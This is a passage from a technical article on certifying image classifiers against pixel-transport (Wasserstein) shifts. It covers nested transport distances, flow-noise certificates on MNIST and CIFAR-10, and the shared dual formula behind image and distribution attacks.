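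The same regime connects the two problems more closely in training. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for a small enough radius, minimizing the worst-case error over the distribution ball selects the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data and, among those, has the largest safe distance, meaning the distance every correctly classified image can move without being misclassified. Training with a fixed budget per image need not select that classifier, because any classifier whose safe distance exceeds the budget does equally well. The result requires a finite data set. For most continuous distributions, some images lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary, so the largest safe distance is zero.

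### A shifted edge under different ground costs

So far, the distance between two images has been the pixel transport distance. Distribution guarantees usually use a pixel norm instead, so they may not cover small movements within an image. If a white stroke two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall shifts one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white, so the Euclidean distance is √40, or about 6.3. If it shifts ten pixels, the Euclidean distance is √80, or about 8.9. The transport distances for these shifts are 1 and 10.

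A Euclidean ball that lets every such image shift by one pixel therefore needs a radius of 6.3, which is 71% of the radius needed for the ten-pixel shift. At this radius, the Gaussian-noise certificate of Kumar and colleagues guarantees only that accuracy falls by no more than 99.8 points, even when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the full range of a pixel's value.

Hu and colleagues measured a similar pattern on MNIST. In transport distance, shifting an image by 20% of its width is 14 times as large a change as the mildest blur, but in Euclidean distance it is only about three times as large. Once the old and new strokes no longer overlap, Euclidean distance does not depend on how far the brightness moved, so it distinguishes poorly between large and small movements.

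### Distances inside distances

The alternative is to use the Wasserstein distance twice. The inner distance measures how far brightness moves between pixels. It serves as the ground metric for the outer distance, which measures how far probability moves between images. Dukler, Li and colleagues use such a nested distance to train image-generating networks in *Wasserstein of Wasserstein Loss for Learning Generative Models* (2019).

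Dukler and colleagues give an example of two black images with one white pixel in each. The Euclidean distance between the images is the same whether the white pixels are neighbours or at opposite corners, but the transport distance equals the distance between the white pixels. They also compare nearest neighbours in CIFAR-10. Under the transport distance, the nearest images look similar to the original even if they are shifted or rotated, while many of the nearest images under the Euclidean distance are mostly white. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) goes further and conjectures that the usual cost, Euclidean distance between pixels, is fundamentally unsuited to images in generative models.

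Computing a nested distance directly means solving a transport problem for every pair of images and then another for the two distributions. Dukler and colleagues consider this infeasible and use a dual formula instead. They train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The dual formula requires that the discriminator's output change no faster than the transport distance. To enforce this, they penalize large differences between the gradients at neighbouring pixels, with more weight on bright pixels. This penalty doesn't cover a uniform increase in brightness, which moves nothing between pixels, so they add a separate term for changes in total brightness.

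Dukler and colleagues use an inner distance of order 2, which is the square root of the average squared distance the brightness travels. It is never smaller than the order-1 distance used for image balls, so a guarantee for the order-1 nested ball also covers their nested ball at the same radius. Their ball is much smaller, however. For example, moving 0.1% of an image's brightness from an isolated pixel to its neighbour gives a distance of 0.001 at order 1 but 0.032 at order 2.

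### Flow noise for shifted data

The nested order-1 ball can be certified without a new network by combining the noise from Levine and Feizi with the theorem about shifted data from Kumar and colleagues. Their 2022 paper applies the theorem to colours, brightness and ordinary pixel noise, not to flows, but the two results fit together exactly.

The theorem requires that the parameters of two changes add when one change is applied after the other. Flows satisfy this, because applying the flow $\delta$ and then $\delta'$ is the same as applying $\delta+\delta'$. The ground cost between two images is then the size of the smallest flow that turns one into the other, which is their city-block transport distance.

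The remaining ingredient is the function $\psi$, which limits how much the distributions of noisy copies can differ for two images at a given distance. Suppose the smallest flow between two images sends an amount $t$ across one border. With Laplace noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noisy flows across that border can be paired so that they agree with probability $e^{-t/(\sqrt2\sigma)}$. The noise is independent across borders, so the probability that all of them agree is the product of these terms, and the exponents add up to the total flow. If all the noisy flows agree, so do the two noisy images. For two images at city-block distance $d$, this gives

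$$\psi(d)=1-e^{-d/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)} .$$

This function is increasing and concave, as the theorem requires. City-block distance is at most √2 times the straight-line distance, so for an average straight-line shift of $\varepsilon$, accuracy falls by at most

$$1-e^{-\varepsilon/\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the largest fall is $1-e^{-0.1}$, or 9.5 percentage points. In Levine and Feizi's tests, a single noisy copy got the correct label 94.95% of the time at this noise level, so the combined guarantee is 85.4%. If they used one noisy copy of each of the 10,000 test digits, using a 99.9% lower confidence limit would reduce the guarantee by about 0.7 points.

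Pixel noise also gives a guarantee for the nested ball, because a transport distance of $\varepsilon$ limits the summed change in the scaled pixels to $2\varepsilon$. Accuracy can then fall by at most $1-e^{-\sqrt2\,\varepsilon/\sigma}$. The table compares the guarantees, in per cent, for an average straight-line shift of 0.001 on MNIST. The last column uses only the median certified radius of the vote with flow noise.

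| Noise level σ | Flow noise: largest fall | Flow noise: guaranteed accuracy | Pixel noise: guaranteed accuracy | Vote: guarantee from the median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 18.1 | 79.8 | 72.8 | 40.1 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 85.4 | 76.1 | 42.4 |
| 0.02 | 4.9 | 74.8 | 60.3 | 39.5 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 31.0 | none |

The difference between 85.4% and 42.4% overstates the advantage of the combined method. The lower figure comes from counting every digit whose radius is below the median as already misclassified. It also applies to a different classifier, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of a digit instead of labelling a single noisy copy.

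The combined method also gives a guarantee for the vote. The vote on an image can be wrong only if at least half of the image's noisy copies get a wrong label. After the shift, at most 14.6% of all noisy copies have wrong labels, so at most 29.1% of the images can get a wrong vote. The vote is therefore at least 70.9% accurate on every distribution in the ball, apart from sampling error in the vote itself. This figure can be compared directly with the 42.4%, because both describe the same classifier.

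The combined guarantee also covers larger shifts. At an average shift of 0.0066, where the bound from the median radius reaches zero, the noisy classifier still has a guaranteed accuracy of about 47%.

On CIFAR-10, the best median radius came from a noise level of 0.0002, where the classifier labels a single noisy copy correctly 75.5% of the time. For an average shift of 0.00002, the combined guarantee is 65.9% and the bound from the median radius is 41.0%. In a colour picture whose values sum to 1,536, a shift of this size moves about 3% of one fully bright value to the next pixel.

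These guarantees cover only very small movements. If every digit shifts by one pixel, the average transport distance is 1. With $\sigma=0.01$, the bound on the fall in accuracy is then $1-e^{-100}$, or almost 100 points, which gives no protection. Limiting the fall to 10 points would take a noise level of about 9.5, but Levine and Feizi found that accuracy on noisy digits dropped to 22.7% at a noise level of just 0.5. A one-pixel shift has a much smaller transport distance than a ten-pixel shift, but the noise levels at which these networks stay accurate are too low to certify either.

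The nested ball also excludes the same changes as the two balls it combines, such as dimmer lighting and different shares of the labels.

The calculation behind the distribution guarantee also gives certificates for single images. If the correct label has a share $p$ of the vote on one image, it keeps at least $p-\psi(d)$ on any image at distance $d$, and the vote can't change as long as this lower bound is above one half. For $p=0.995$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the safe straight-line radius is 0.0068, compared with 0.0132 from Levine and Feizi's formula. Their radius is larger here because their formula compares the probabilities of each outcome, whereas $\psi$ uses only the largest difference between the two distributions. The same noise therefore certifies both single images and average accuracy, but getting the best result for each guarantee takes a separate calculation.

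### The same dual with different meanings

The attacks on the two balls also share a calculation. In each round, the Frank–Wolfe attack of Wu and colleagues maximizes a linear approximation of the loss. If $x_i$ is the original brightness of pixel $i$, $g_j$ is the loss gradient at pixel $j$, $C_{ij}$ is the distance between the pixels and $b$ is the budget, their dual formula for this step becomes

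$$\max_P\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,g_j\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda b+\sum_i x_i\max_j\big(g_j-\lambda C_{ij}\big)\Big\}.$$

The maximum is over the permitted transport plans, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for moving a unit of brightness by one pixel. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best plan moves each pixel's brightness to where the gradient minus $\lambda$ times the distance moved is highest. This has the same form as the duality formula for distribution balls at order 1.

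Suppose a row of three pixels has brightness (0.5, 0.5, 0), the gradient is (0, 1, 3) and the budget is 0.25. Before the attack, the linear function equals 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Moving brightness from the second pixel to the third raises the function's value by 2 per unit of brightness, the largest increase available per pixel travelled. The adversary uses the whole budget on this move, which gives the picture (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and a value of 1.0.

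The dual gives the same answer when its multiplier is 2. Each unit of brightness in the first pixel contributes 0 if it stays and −1 if it moves to the second or third pixel, so it stays. Each unit in the second pixel contributes 1 whether it stays or moves to the third. The total is 2 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.0. This is the minimum; the total is 1.75 when the multiplier is 1 and 1.25 when it is 3.

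Now let the three places be whole images with the same label, spaced one unit apart. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the classifier's losses on them are 0, 1 and 3. If the adversary can only move probability between these three images, and by at most 0.25 on average, the worst average loss is 1.0. To reach it, the adversary moves half of the second image's probability to the third. Every number is the same as before:

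| Number | One step of an image attack | Attack on a distribution |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | brightness of three pixels | probability of three images |
| (0, 1, 3) | gradient of the loss at each pixel | loss on each image |
| 0.25 | brightness × pixels travelled | average distance between images |
| 2 | price of moving brightness by one pixel | price of moving probability by one unit |
| 1.0 | linear estimate of the loss, up to a constant | exact worst average loss |

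Both problems also have a tie when the transport penalty is 2, and only the budget then determines how much brightness or probability should move. Wu and colleagues break this kind of tie by adding a small entropy term.

### Linear averages and nonlinear networks

The last row of the table shows the main difference. The average loss is linear in the distribution because it is the sum of each image's loss times its probability. A network's loss is not linear in the image, so for an image attack the dual is exact only for the linear approximation at the current step.

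For example, suppose the true loss for a three-pixel image $z$ is $z_2+3z_3+16z_3^2$. At the original picture (0.5, 0.5, 0), the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (0, 1, 3), as before. The dual of the linear step therefore gives 1.0, but the true loss at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) is 2.0. The picture halfway between these two has a loss of 1.0, while a distribution that gives each of those two pictures probability one half has an average loss of 1.25.

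The dual value of a linear step is not a certificate, because it can be lower than a loss the adversary can reach. Repeating the steps produces a stronger attack but still no certificate. Wu and colleagues point out that projected gradient ascent finds the best attack if the loss is concave in the image. For the nonconcave losses of real networks, they can only guarantee a stationary point, where no small step increases the loss to first order. An image with a much higher loss may lie elsewhere in the ball.

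The distribution dual doesn't remove the network's nonlinearity either, because it still needs a search for each image. With pixel transport as the ground cost, each search looks for the altered image $x'$ that maximizes

$$\ell(x',y)-\lambda\,W(x,x') .$$

This is an image attack with a penalty on transport instead of a fixed budget. If it stops at a local maximum, it may underestimate the worst average loss. The flow-noise certificate avoids this search because $\psi$ bounds the effect of a shift on every possible classifier.
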